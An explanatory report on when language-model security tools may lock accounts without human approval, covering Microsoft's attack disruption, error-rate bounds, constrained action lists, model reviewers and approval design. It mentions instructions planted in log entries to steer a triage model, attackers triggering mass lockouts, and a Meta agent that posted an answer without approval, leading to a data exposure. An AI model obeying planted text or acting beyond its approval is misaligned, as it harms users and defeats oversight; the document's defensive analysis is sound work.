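The 39% is also an average across employee and service accounts, and may not hold for either. Suppose 200 of the 242 flags concern employees and 93 of those are real, while only 2 of the 42 flags on service accounts are real. Then *p* is 47% for employees and 5% for service accounts. Such a gap is plausible because a model can easily mistake a nightly backup for data theft. A team should measure *p* separately for each kind of account it wants to lock.

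Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought language models should lean towards false alarms, since a missed attack is so much worse. This tuning lowers *p*. One red teamer reasoned that people would do the final verification. That makes sense when a false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to check, but not when the flag itself triggers the lock. If the model in the example caught 99% of attacks but wrongly flagged 10% of harmless alerts, wrong lockouts would rise from 147 to 490 and *p* would fall to 17%. A team that starts acting automatically on an existing triage model's output should check whether the model was tuned for human review.

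The formula assumes that the approver is always right. If an analyst would wrongly approve lockouts for a quarter of the false alarms, waiting for approval prevents three quarters of the wrong lockouts. That lowers the payment account's threshold only slightly, from 91% to 88%.

### What a delay costs

*D* depends on how quickly the attacker acts compared with the person who has to approve the action. Microsoft describes an intrusion in which the attackers tried to encrypt devices through a stolen user account about half an hour after their activity began. An analyst who answered within ten minutes could have stopped them, but the next morning would have been too late.

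Another case suggests that even a ten-minute wait can be too long. At QNET, a direct-selling company, Microsoft's software detected a malicious program that was already running on a computer. The software cut the computer off from the network 128 seconds after the first detection and spent 102 of those seconds connecting the alerts and choosing a response. Microsoft believes that waiting for a person might have given the attacker time to steal credentials and make the access permanent.

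Other attacks are much slower. Microsoft reports that when its software began to take the target's importance into account, it stopped attacks on high-value assets "several days earlier" in 40% of the incidents where it acted. In attacks that last for days, a twenty-minute wait often makes little difference, unless it comes just before the attacker does serious damage.

All this evidence comes from a company that sells fast automatic response. It shows that some attackers can begin encryption within half an hour, but not how many do. It also doesn't measure the time between a thief's first sign-in and the first stolen email, which the accountant's employer would need to know. A team can measure its own response time by recording how long its analysts take to answer an approval request at different hours.

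Those response times can change the decision for the same account. If an analyst answers within five minutes during the day, *D* for the ordinary employee might be only $50. The threshold is then 80%, and the system should wait for the analyst if *p* is 39%. At 3 a.m., with nobody on shift, *D* is $2,000 again and the system should lock the account.

A team can also lower *E* by choosing a milder action. Suppose a sales manager has to submit a tender tonight. Locking her account overnight would cost $20,000 if the alarm is false, and waiting would cost $5,000 if it is real. The threshold is 80%, which rules out an automatic lock. But ending her sessions might cost only $50 if the alarm is false and prevent $3,000 of the $5,000 loss if it is real. The threshold for that action is 50/3,050, or 1.6%. The system can end her sessions immediately and leave the decision about the lock to an analyst.

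### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender security products, is the best argument for acting quickly. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and acts without approval. In November 2026, Microsoft reported in *defender news* posts that the system disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month and stops ransomware in 30 seconds on average.

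The software can disable a user in Entra ID, in the company's own Active Directory (the older directory that runs on its servers), or in both if the two are linked. It can also act more narrowly and "contain" a user, which blocks the stolen identity on protected devices but leaves the account enabled at the identity provider. Microsoft says this helps target the attack while preserving normal business communication where possible.

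The software can block traffic to and from a compromised computer, or isolate the computer so that it can reach little besides the security services. Isolation ends automatically after a limited time. Microsoft has so far limited automatic isolation to workstations, so it would not affect the critical server that worried the SOC manager.

The preview actions for Okta and AWS date from late 2025. For Okta, an administrator creates a secret token that lets Microsoft's software act directly in Okta. *Disrupt AWS attacks automatically in Microsoft Sentinel* (eyalh, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog, describes two cases for AWS. If a thief uses a stolen Entra ID account to enter AWS, the software disables that account, ends its session and adds an AWS rule that denies the thief further activity. If the thief has stolen an account that exists only in AWS, the software adds only the deny rule.

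In the post's example, the software disabled the stolen account and the AWS administrator role that the thief had taken on. When the thief tried a second AWS account, created earlier as a way back in, the software disabled that too. Speed helps because a thief who loses one account can immediately try another. But several administrators may share one AWS role, so disabling a role can affect more people than disabling an account.

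Microsoft claims a confidence level of 99% or higher for these containment actions, based on production data. It defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that turn out to be right, which is *p*. At 99%, acting at once would be cheaper even for the payment account in the example.

The figure needs some caution because Microsoft uses machine learning and its own experts to decide which detections count as false alarms, and nobody outside the company has checked the result. The figure is also an average over many customers, and precision may be lower for service accounts. If each of the 68,000 monthly disruptions counts as one detection, a 1% error rate would mean up to 680 mistakes a month, some of which could affect several accounts. Cyber Security News reports a threshold above 99.99%, which would cut that to about seven. Microsoft's documentation is the better source, but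 it gives no count of legitimate users who lost access.

Language models play some part in Microsoft's attack disruption, but Microsoft doesn't explain how large. It lists "dedicated small language models" alongside decision trees, neural networks and models that analyse connections between accounts and devices. In the AWS example, a Security Copilot agent added an alert and a written explanation to the incident, but eyalh doesn't say whether such an alert can trigger a lockout. Microsoft's system acts on a combination of specialised detectors, which Microsoft first tests without letting them act and then introduces gradually. A team that connects a general-purpose model to its own playbook therefore can't assume that its model would also reach 99%.

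To undo an automatic action, an analyst opens the incident and clicks to enable the user or release the device, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. The role the analyst needs depends on whether the account belongs to Active Directory, Entra ID or Okta. Microsoft lists ending a user's sessions as an action for Entra ID and Okta but not for Active Directory, so the mild action that suited the sales manager isn't available for every account.

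An analyst can undo an action only after recognising it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The lockout was correct, but the analysts didn't realise their own software had done it, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in the security leadership. Microsoft's incident page now shows a yellow banner and a tag when the software has acted.

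Customers can exclude particular users, devices and network addresses from automated responses, but they have to open a support case to turn off the whole feature. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exclusions. For most accounts, this advice follows from the formula. If *p* really is 99%, excluding an account makes sense only when a wrong lockout would do more than 99 times as much harm as waiting.

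Microsoft notes that attack disruption runs without approval even on device groups set to the "Semi" level of automation, which requires approval for some or all repairs. To exclude those devices from attack disruption, an administrator has to choose "No automated response", which also turns off Microsoft's other automatic investigations on them.

Microsoft treats the same action differently before and during an attack. Its new vulnerability shielding restricts access to a system that has an unpatched flaw. Before an attack, an agent proposes the restrictions, tests them against 90 days of past activity and waits for the customer's approval. Microsoft says that once attack disruption detects an attack in progress, the software applies them immediately. This fits the formula because an attack in progress raises both *p* and *D*.

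### When one error hits many accounts

The formula weighs each account separately, which works only if the cost of a wrong lockout doesn't depend on how many others happen at the same time. Suppose the model flags 100 employees in ten minutes because of one false signal. At 39% and $200 each, every account meets the formula's condition for locking. But if the help desk can restore ten accounts an hour, the last employee waits ten hours and the average wait is about five. The $200 estimate was for one locked-out employee who could get help quickly and ask a colleague to cover in the meantime.

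The probability is also unreliable, because the team measured *p* on ordinary days, when most alerts had separate causes. A hundred flags in ten minutes could come from a mass attack or from a shared fault like the one behind the Entra lockouts.

An attacker can cause such a burst deliberately. Enriquez (2026) tested this on attack disruption in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. As CSO Online reports, Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working through several of them. Once the detections reached high confidence, the software disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain.

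This was a small laboratory test, and a company with well-configured systems would probably do better. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, said attackers can use such features to lock out administrators if the customer leaves the features unconfigured. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that it recommends targeted exclusions over opting out entirely. That advice is a little more permissive than its documentation.

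The software may have been right about many of the accounts, because the imitation intruder was using them, but disabling all of them caused the damage. A more accurate model wouldn't prevent this, so an automatic action also needs a limit on how many accounts it may change before a person has to decide. If the 242 flags in the earlier example arrived over a month, about eight a day, a limit of ten lockouts an hour would rarely interrupt normal work.

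This is also the reason to exclude the emergency access account, despite Microsoft's general advice. The formula can't measure how valuable the account is during a mass lockout. Considered alone, the account looks like a poor candidate for exclusion because a thief could do enormous damage with it. Once it is excluded, the team has to protect and monitor it in other ways.

### How many clean cases are enough

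A team that wants a system to act on administrators' accounts without approval needs evidence that it rarely makes mistakes on them. A run of correct decisions is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, on a Microsoft forum, Dylan reassures another user that attack disruption seldom triggered and was "100% justified" whenever it did. If "seldom" means five times, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%.

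That figure comes from a short calculation. If the system is wrong in a share *r* of cases, the probability of seeing *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *r* at which this probability falls to 5%. With a higher error rate, such a clean run would be even less likely. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works well once *n* is above about 30. It implies that 300 cases without a wrong action support the claim that fewer than 1% of actions are wrong. A company that sees 20 administrator cases a year would need 15 years to collect that many.

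| Clean cases in a row | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Time needed at 20 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 3 months |
| 10 | 26% | 6 months |
| 33 | 9% | 20 months |
| 100 | 3% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1% | 15 years |

The number of cases needed depends on the account's threshold, so some accounts need fewer than 300. For the payment account in the example, the error rate has to be below 9.1%, which takes about 33 cases without an error. For the ordinary employee, it only has to be below 90.9%, so almost any record is enough. A single error raises the number of cases needed to support "under 1%" from 300 to about 475, which would take nearly 24 years at the same pace.

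The cases also have to be independent. If one false signal locks 100 accounts, that counts as one case, and so do 100 correct lockouts during one large attack. Someone must have checked each outcome, because a user who was wrongly locked out may not have complained if they were on holiday. And 300 cases without an error among ordinary employees are weak evidence about administrators, who use unusual tools and sign in at odd hours.

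A vendor can collect cases much faster than a company that builds its own system. Microsoft disrupts 68,000 attacks a month, so it sees 300 in about three hours. But its record covers its customers as a whole, so it can't show how the software would treat one company's payroll export that runs under an employee's name.

### What resets the count

The calculation assumes that the system and the cases stay the same, so the count restarts whenever the model version, the prompt, the sources of evidence or the playbook's final action changes.

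SOCs change models often. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed said they always used up-to-date models and routinely tracked which performed best. If a team switches every six months and sees 20 administrator cases a year, each version handles about ten. Even if a version makes no mistakes on those cases, the upper bound on its error rate is still 26%. Such a team can never justify unattended action on administrators' accounts from live cases alone.

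A team can keep some of the value of its record by running the new version on the old cases and having an analyst review every verdict that changes. If the new version gets all 300 right, that is useful evidence about the kinds of alerts the company has already seen. It is weaker evidence than 300 new cases would provide, especially if the team adjusted the prompt until the old ones came out right.

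A customer using a vendor's system may not know when to restart its record of clean cases. Microsoft maintains its models through continuous engineering "rather than a single static release point". That probably improves the system over time, but a company's clean cases from last year may describe software that no longer exists, so the customer has to rely on Microsoft's own testing. Each newly covered platform also needs its own record, and Microsoft doesn't give separate precision figures for the Okta and AWS previews.

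Attackers can make a record out of date even if the software never changes. In the intrusion that reached encryption after half an hour, Microsoft's software contained the stolen account, and the attackers tried to get around it later that day using other accounts. Practitioners disagree about how quickly attacks change overall. Almost all interviewees linked a model's decline over time to new threats, but one security chief said the attacks on their organisation had stayed largely the same for five to ten years. Both could be true, because attackers can keep using phishing while changing the small details a model uses to recognise it.

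Changes inside the company can also make the model's past accuracy irrelevant. For example, if the company moves everyone to a new VPN, hundreds of ordinary sign-ins will come from unfamiliar places, and the model's record on impossible-travel alerts will no longer apply. The team should go back to approving those lockouts by hand until it has checked enough new cases.

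## Separating the model's proposal from its execution

The job can be divided so that the model fills in a structured request and ordinary code decides whether to run it. The model has no password or key that would let it act. A good reason for this division is that the code's checks work the same way with every model, while a team has to restart its count of error-free cases whenever it changes the model.

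### From request to result

The model can request only actions from a list that people have written. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with six actions: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a template. The model supplies the action and a value such as an address, and software turns them into a command for Windows, Linux or macOS. Planted text can still influence which action the model picks, but it can't make the model write a new command.

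The model identifies the target account with a pointer such as "account 1 in alert 4471", and code reads the account's ID from the stored alert. This prevents the copying errors that lead to identifier substitution, although the model can still point to the wrong account if the alert lists several.

Code then looks up the account in the directory and stops unless exactly one record matches. The search must allow at least two results, because a limit of one could hide a second match, as in the online shop that Zhao and colleagues simulated.

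The next step is a policy check specific to the decision class. The code must take the facts it needs from the directory and the team's list of privileged and service accounts, not from the model. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes formally verified policy code, but a language model fills in the values that the code checks. If the model wrongly enters "ordinary employee", even correct code will approve the request. *ActGov* (2026) adds a useful check on where a value came from, because an address that the user typed is safer than one from an untrusted email. However, it uses a model to classify the source, so this check can also fail.

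If the request passes, the code obtains a credential that permits only the necessary kind of action and expires soon after. Microsoft has a separate permission for ending sessions, so software that only ends sessions doesn't need the right to change accounts. The narrowest option Microsoft offers for disabling an account combines one permission to enable and disable accounts with another to read user records. Cisco's *Microsoft Entra ID* action for disabling users also accepts permission to change the whole directory, which is far more than it needs.

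Even the narrow permission covers every user in the directory, so it can't stop the software from locking out the wrong person. It also lets the software enable accounts, which is a class 4 action, so the code has to block that command. Administrators have better protection because disabling their accounts requires an additional directory role. If the team doesn't give the software that role, Entra ID will reject the command even if the policy check fails to stop it.

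Finally, the software records the model's proposal, the account it identified from that proposal, the command it sent and the result. Hogkinson recommends recording the proposal and the account separately from the action so that an investigator can find where the target changed. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also attach an undo script to the incident ticket.

After disabling an account, software from the security vendor Attic reads the record back to confirm the change. Ended sessions are harder to confirm, because Microsoft warns that tokens can keep working for a few minutes after a request to end sessions succeeds. The request also doesn't end the sessions of external users, who sign in through their own organisation. The log should therefore record that Microsoft accepted the request, not that the user has lost access.

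### Two people called s.martin

Suppose a company employs Sophie Martin in Lyon and Stefan Martin in Hamburg, whose sign-in names both begin with "s.martin". An alert reports a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, followed by a new forwarding rule. The model proposes suspending the account for an hour, which is a class 2 action and could run unattended.

| Field | Value | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
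| Alert | 4471 | Software |
| Action | Suspend account for 60 minutes | Model, from the list |
| Target | Account 1 in alert 4471 | Model, as a pointer |
| Evidence | Sign-in entry 88, mailbox entry 12 | Model, as pointers |
| Reason | "New country, then a new forwarding rule" | Model, in its own words |

The code opens the alert and finds the name "s.martin", with no domain and no user ID. Microsoft calls this a weak identifier because it may fit more than one account. A name with its domain, or the user's ID, would be a strong one. The directory search returns two people, so the request stops there. The code doesn't go on to the policy check or obtain a credential, and the analyst sees a message like this:

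For example, a model proposes suspending "s.martin", but two accounts match: Sophie Martin in Purchasing in Lyon, and Stefan Martin in Logistics in Hamburg. The alert contains no domain or user ID, so the system changes neither account. It reports both matches, and a reviewer can open sign-in entry 88 to identify the user.

The user ID in the sign-in entry belongs to Stefan. The analyst can now suspend the right account and ask an engineer to correct the detection rule so that future alerts include the ID.

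This problem has become more likely in Microsoft Sentinel, which collects an organisation's logs and alerts. Its account name field sometimes used to hold the full sign-in name, but since 1 July 2026 it has held only the part before the @ sign. Rules that look for the full name may therefore stop matching. *Changing the Account Name Entity Mapping in Microsoft Sentinel* (sagiyagen365, 2026) recommends matching with "contains" or "starts with" and using the new field for the domain. Partial matching is fine for sorting incidents, but a playbook that suspended every account starting with "s.martin" would lock out both Martins and anyone called S. Martinez.

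The target can also be missing. According to Microsoft, Sentinel drops an account from an alert if the alert identifies it only by a generic name such as "administrator" or "root". The code should then stop rather than fall back on a name in the model's explanation.

When a call is refused because its target is ambiguous, the refusal should go to a person rather than back to the model. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that returns refused calls to the agent so that it can correct itself without bothering the user. This works well when a field is missing. But if the call was refused because the lookup found two Martins, the model could try again with the likelier one, and the second request would pass the lookup.

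### PocketAgents

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, tested this kind of design against attacks on a small emulated company network. Each of their agents consists of three files:

- The manifest lists what starts the agent, which actions it may request, which fields its report must contain, and how many log queries it may make.
- The prompt explains how to investigate.
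- The context file describes the local network, including trusted parts of the network and servers that run monitoring software.

A team can add an agent by writing three new files if the shared code already supports the action. A reviewer can then read the manifest to see what the new agent may do.

Barbieri and colleagues put code they call a typed boundary between the agent's report and the network. It accepts a report only if the required fields are present, each holds the right type of value, and the action is in the manifest. The target must also appear in the logs that the agent read, but the prototype doesn't yet enforce this rule, so Barbieri and colleagues checked it after the trials.

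The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware campaign that hit Colonial Pipeline. One agent looked for connections to the attacker's control server, and the other looked for data leaving the network. Both could request only a network block. Each agent was tested three times with each of three models, for a total of 18 trials. Barbieri and colleagues had planned 36, but the providers rejected requests to three other models.

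| Outcome | Meaning | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| valid_block | The code accepted the report and blocked the connection | 13 |
| no_action | The report was valid but didn't confirm an attack | 1 |
| schema_fail | The final report was missing or malformed | 4 |
| unsupported_action | The manifest didn't include the action | 0 |
| budget_exhaust | The agent reached its query or time limit | 0 |
| ungrounded | The target wasn't in the logs the agent read | 0 |

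GPT-5.2 stopped the attack in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two. In these 13 trials, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, and the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

The code acts only on a report in the model's final answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's one failure, the model produced eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the code did nothing. Barbieri and colleagues defend this rule because an agent may have abandoned an earlier conclusion. The rule is sensible, but in four trials a real attack succeeded after the agent failed to deliver a usable report. A SOC should therefore send every rejected report to an analyst immediately.

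The experiment shows that the design can work from alert to block, and that the outcome classes help a team see why a response failed. It doesn't show that the boundary reduces wrong actions, because every trial contained an attack and no model ran without the boundary for comparison. All 13 blocks were on the right target, but by the calculation for clean cases, 13 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 21%. The limit could be higher, because the trials repeated one attack and weren't independent.

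The target check can also pass a report that names the wrong target, if that target appears in the logs. In one trial, the logs showed two connections to the same outside address, one from the attacker's program and one carrying ordinary monitoring traffic. GPT-5.2 correctly chose the first, but a report naming the second would also have passed all three checks. So would a report naming the wrong Martin, if the agent had read both Martins' sign-in records.

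### How well fixed checks perform

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses an airline customer service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings with tools that accept any well-formed command, even one that breaks the airline's rules. When the agent was GPT-4o mini, 78% of its failures produced no error message. Identity providers have the same weakness as these tools, since they will disable any valid account if the caller has permission.

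Reddy and colleagues added four checks, called gates, that each read the proposed command and the current database before allowing a change. With the gates, GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%, and a repeat with three times as many trials found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test. Both models are now old, and newer ones may break the rules less often.

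The gates were especially effective against false claims. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate worked because it checked the booking itself and didn't rely on what the customer said. A SOC can use the same approach when an attacker may have written part of the evidence.

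But a fixed check can also be consistently wrong. The cancellation gate blocked 161 commands, all correctly, while a gate for baggage rules blocked 42, only two of them correctly. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing whether the rules cover enough cases and having other people write some of the test scenarios.

A team also has to decide what happens when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the command run so that a software bug wouldn't block legitimate changes. For an account lockout, stopping and calling an analyst is safer, because otherwise an attacker who can crash the gate can bypass it.

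### A valid request for the wrong reason

Suppose the Frankfurt accountant really is in São Paulo on business, but the model misses her travel booking and requests a one-hour block on her account. The request passes every check because the action is on the list, the ID is hers, she isn't an administrator and the credential works. The block takes effect, and she can't sign in to her email.

Koutidis and colleagues found a related problem when they fed their system 54 invented alerts from three kinds of attack. The model proposed 41 actions. For password guessing, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. For a malicious program, it chose the right action but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. They say their format check would reject this target, but the check would presumably accept the ID of a different process on the same machine.

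In the third attack, someone misused a valid account. The model proposed four times to block the attacker's IP address, probably because the address stood out in the log, but never proposed disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues count these errors as contained because the action came from the permitted list. That overstates the protection, because the attacker could have signed in again from another address. No command ran in any of these tests because all 41 proposals required manual approval.

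Some checks can test part of the model's reasoning. Roy and Singh compare a suspected attack path with a map of the network and its access rights, which rules out attacks that couldn't have happened. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require evidence from two sources before their system reaches a verdict. Neither check would have helped the accountant, because a sign-in from Brazil was possible and several sources would have confirmed it.

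### Whether a fixed list defeats the purpose

One objection to a fixed list of responses is that it removes the flexibility for which a company chose a language model. A new kind of attack may need a response that nobody thought to include. Koutidis and colleagues concede that their list favours containment over repairs such as installing a patch or restoring an earlier configuration.

However, most of the model's flexibility is useful in the investigation, which can stay open-ended. The agents in PocketAgents write their own log queries, within a limit, and can only read the results. That freedom let GPT-5.2 separate the attacker's connection from the monitoring traffic at the same address. It then needed only an ordinary network block. Account theft is similar, because there are many ways to steal an account but only a few useful first responses, such as ending sessions or blocking sign-ins.

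If the right response isn't on the list, the company has to wait for a person. A team can reduce this problem by including "no suitable action" as an option, so that the model doesn't have to choose the nearest match. The team can then review the cases where the model chose that option and decide what to add to the list.

*BlueSTAR* (2026) uses fixed rules to respond to known threats at once, while a language model separately considers signals the rules don't cover. This keeps the fast response predictable, but the model's proposals still need the checks described above.

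### A second model as reviewer

Code can't judge whether the reason for a lockout is good, so designers may want to ask another model. Several of the systems that *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists use a model to check an agent's actions. However, two models often fail on the same cases, an overlap that Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio measures.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Each judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

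*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent models would have been expected to do that less than once.

The models in the test were wrong 32.5% of the time on average. For two models with that error rate, that correlation means both are wrong on 19% of items, instead of the 11% expected if their errors were independent. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, so the correlation may be different for security alerts.

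Choosing better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models are more likely to share errors, as are models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of model built for making decisions.

A second model can find some errors that the first misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, not from using a different model. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than Opus. Song worked alone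 and had to exclude some records of doubtful origin, so the result needs repeating.

The question a reviewing model is asked may matter as much as which model is used. Koutidis and colleagues used the same model to look for instructions planted in log entries, with and without an extra call that asked specifically about them. With the extra call, the share of 200 attack texts it caught rose from 25% to 94.5%, while it wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless entries. Asking a reviewer a narrow question, such as "Does any log entry contradict this verdict?", could therefore be more useful than asking whether it agrees.

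Reviews also take time. In the test by Koutidis and colleagues, the extra calls raised the median response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a model reviewer made airline simulations take 74% longer, whereas a fixed check took microseconds. Delaying a lockout by 14 seconds is usually acceptable, so the delay is a minor objection here.

A second model is safest when it can stop actions but can't approve any that the code has refused. Its mistakes can then delay the right response, but they can't lock anyone out. It should see the original log entries without the first model's explanation, because that explanation might lead it to make the same mistake. If it stops an action, the request goes to an analyst.

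## How to design the human approval step

According to Futurism's summary of reports by The Information and The Verge, a software engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent in March 2026 to analyse a technical question that someone had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and another employee acted on it. As a result, engineers could open sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

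Meta told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent only answered a question. It added that the employee knew from a footer that a bot had written the answer, and that the engineer who acted on it could have prevented the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks".

An employee decided to make the change, so this wasn't an automatic action as defined here. But the employee had little help in noticing the mistake, because a footer that identifies a bot doesn't help anyone judge whether its answer is right. Futurism doesn't report what the employee changed, or whether Meta's software showed who would gain access. A list of the people and data affected might have stopped the employee even if the advice looked sound.

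Human approval is a safeguard only if the approver can tell wrong requests from right ones. Experiments suggest that people often can't, especially after seeing a machine's answer.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In the most relevant experiment, a randomised trial run by Microsoft (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*), 167 outside security analysts each sorted 25 emails into malicious and harmless. Fifty-two analysts worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent was involved.

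The agent made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email marked "harmless" and one harmless email marked "malicious". Both false verdicts came with a plausible explanation.

| Planted verdict | Wrong answers by analysts who saw it | Wrong answers by analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" on a malicious email | 46% | 17% |
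| "Malicious" on a harmless email | 54% | 48% |

Only the difference for false "harmless" verdicts was statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept "malicious" verdicts without question. That would be reassuring for lockouts, since a request to disable an account normally starts with such a verdict. But each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, and by a rough calculation the true effect could range from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 points more.

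More than half of these analysts accepted the false alarm, which is also worrying. Those without the agent did hardly better, possibly because of how Bono rewarded them. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they had more to gain from flagging a doubtful email than from clearing it. A SOC that praises analysts for stopping attacks but never mentions wrong lockouts gives its approvers a similar incentive.

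People without security experience can also benefit from a model's advice but still follow it when it is wrong. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 34 people on phishing emails and 24 on network intrusions, with and without an LLM assistant, in varying order. In 28 cases, participants replaced a wrong answer with the assistant's right one. In eight cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in 14 they ignored correct advice. In the phishing test, the odds of following the assistant were almost five times as high when it sounded certain. The assistants ran on Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models probably give wrong advice less often, but approvers may also trust them more.

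Experience doesn't fully protect reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms from 40 cases, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

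People follow wrong AI advice much less often when the task is easy. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about 18% of the general public followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 8% of cadets at the US Military Academy. The difference might come from the cadets' training or from how the academy selects its students, and this comparison can't separate the two.

The SOC practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance as the top risk, and a few admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, limited expertise and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. Some also felt less responsible for a decision they shared with a model. One SOC manager expected reviews to disappear gradually. After the tool had worked well for a while, people would skip a review because it was easier, and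 then "they skip it again and again".

Telling approvers to be careful is unlikely to prevent careless approvals. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that even experts become complacent about reliable automation, and that training does little to prevent it. The approval step itself has to make it easier to check an action than to approve it without checking.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

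Ghanem proposes that approvers record their own judgement before the system shows them the model's recommendation. A person who reads the recommendation first tends to adopt the model's assumptions and miss the same errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier studies of people using AI advice, which found that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

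Bono's trial is indirect evidence for the same idea, although he draws a different conclusion. Analysts who saw the agent's "harmless" verdicts usually agreed with them, so he argues that there is little benefit in showing analysts these emails. Microsoft's agent therefore closes them without review. But an analyst's review is much more useful if the verdict stays hidden. Analysts who worked without the agent caught 83% of the malicious emails that it wrongly labelled harmless, compared with 54% for analysts who saw the verdict.

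Bono's approach saves time because only about 12% of the emails in his sample were malicious. A team can keep most of that saving by having analysts check a sample of the closed cases without seeing the verdict.

For a lockout, the approver would open the evidence and choose from the same list of actions the model had, including "no action". The system would then reveal the model's proposal. If the two choices match, the code can continue with its checks. If they differ, a second analyst decides, also without seeing the proposal first.

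Hiding the model's verdict from the approver has two weaknesses. First, the approver can still infer from the request that the model flagged something. Mixing in some alerts that the model classified as harmless would make that inference less reliable and would also uncover missed attacks, but it adds work. Second, the model may have selected the evidence. If it missed the accountant's travel booking and the screen shows only what it read, the approver will probably make the same mistake. Ordinary code should therefore collect a standard set of records for each type of alert, regardless of which records the model read.

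Nobody has tested this procedure on lockouts. Ghanem presents its benefit as a hypothesis, which would fail if the order of verdict and judgement made no measurable difference.

### What the approver should see

The table shows what a complete request might contain if the model proposes disabling the Frankfurt accountant's account after the sign-in from São Paulo. The approver sees the target and the evidence first, and sees the proposed action only after recording a judgement.

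| Part of the request | Example | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target | Her name, department and user ID; no administrator role | Directory |
| Evidence for theft | Sign-in from São Paulo at 9:50; new rule forwarding mail outside the company at 9:54 | Identity provider's log; mail server's log |
| Evidence against | Calendar entry for a trip to Brazil, which a thief in the mailbox could have added | Calendar |
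| Action | Disable this account in Entra ID | The command that the code will send |
| Reach | One person, who releases supplier payments on Fridays | Thirteen months of activity logs |
| Undo | The identity team enables the account, in 12 minutes at the last test; she must sign in again everywhere | The team's test records |
| If nobody answers | The system calls the on-call manager at 10:10; at 10:25 the request lapses and the account stays enabled | The team's rules |

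The evidence shown to the approver has to be the original log entries, not the model's description of them. The summaries that Kramer and colleagues tested contained errors. One implied that a compromised machine was running a machine-learning model, which made the machine seem more important than it was. Others described repairs that nobody had made. An approver who read only the summary might have chosen too strong a response in the first case and, believing the problem was fixed, no response in the second.

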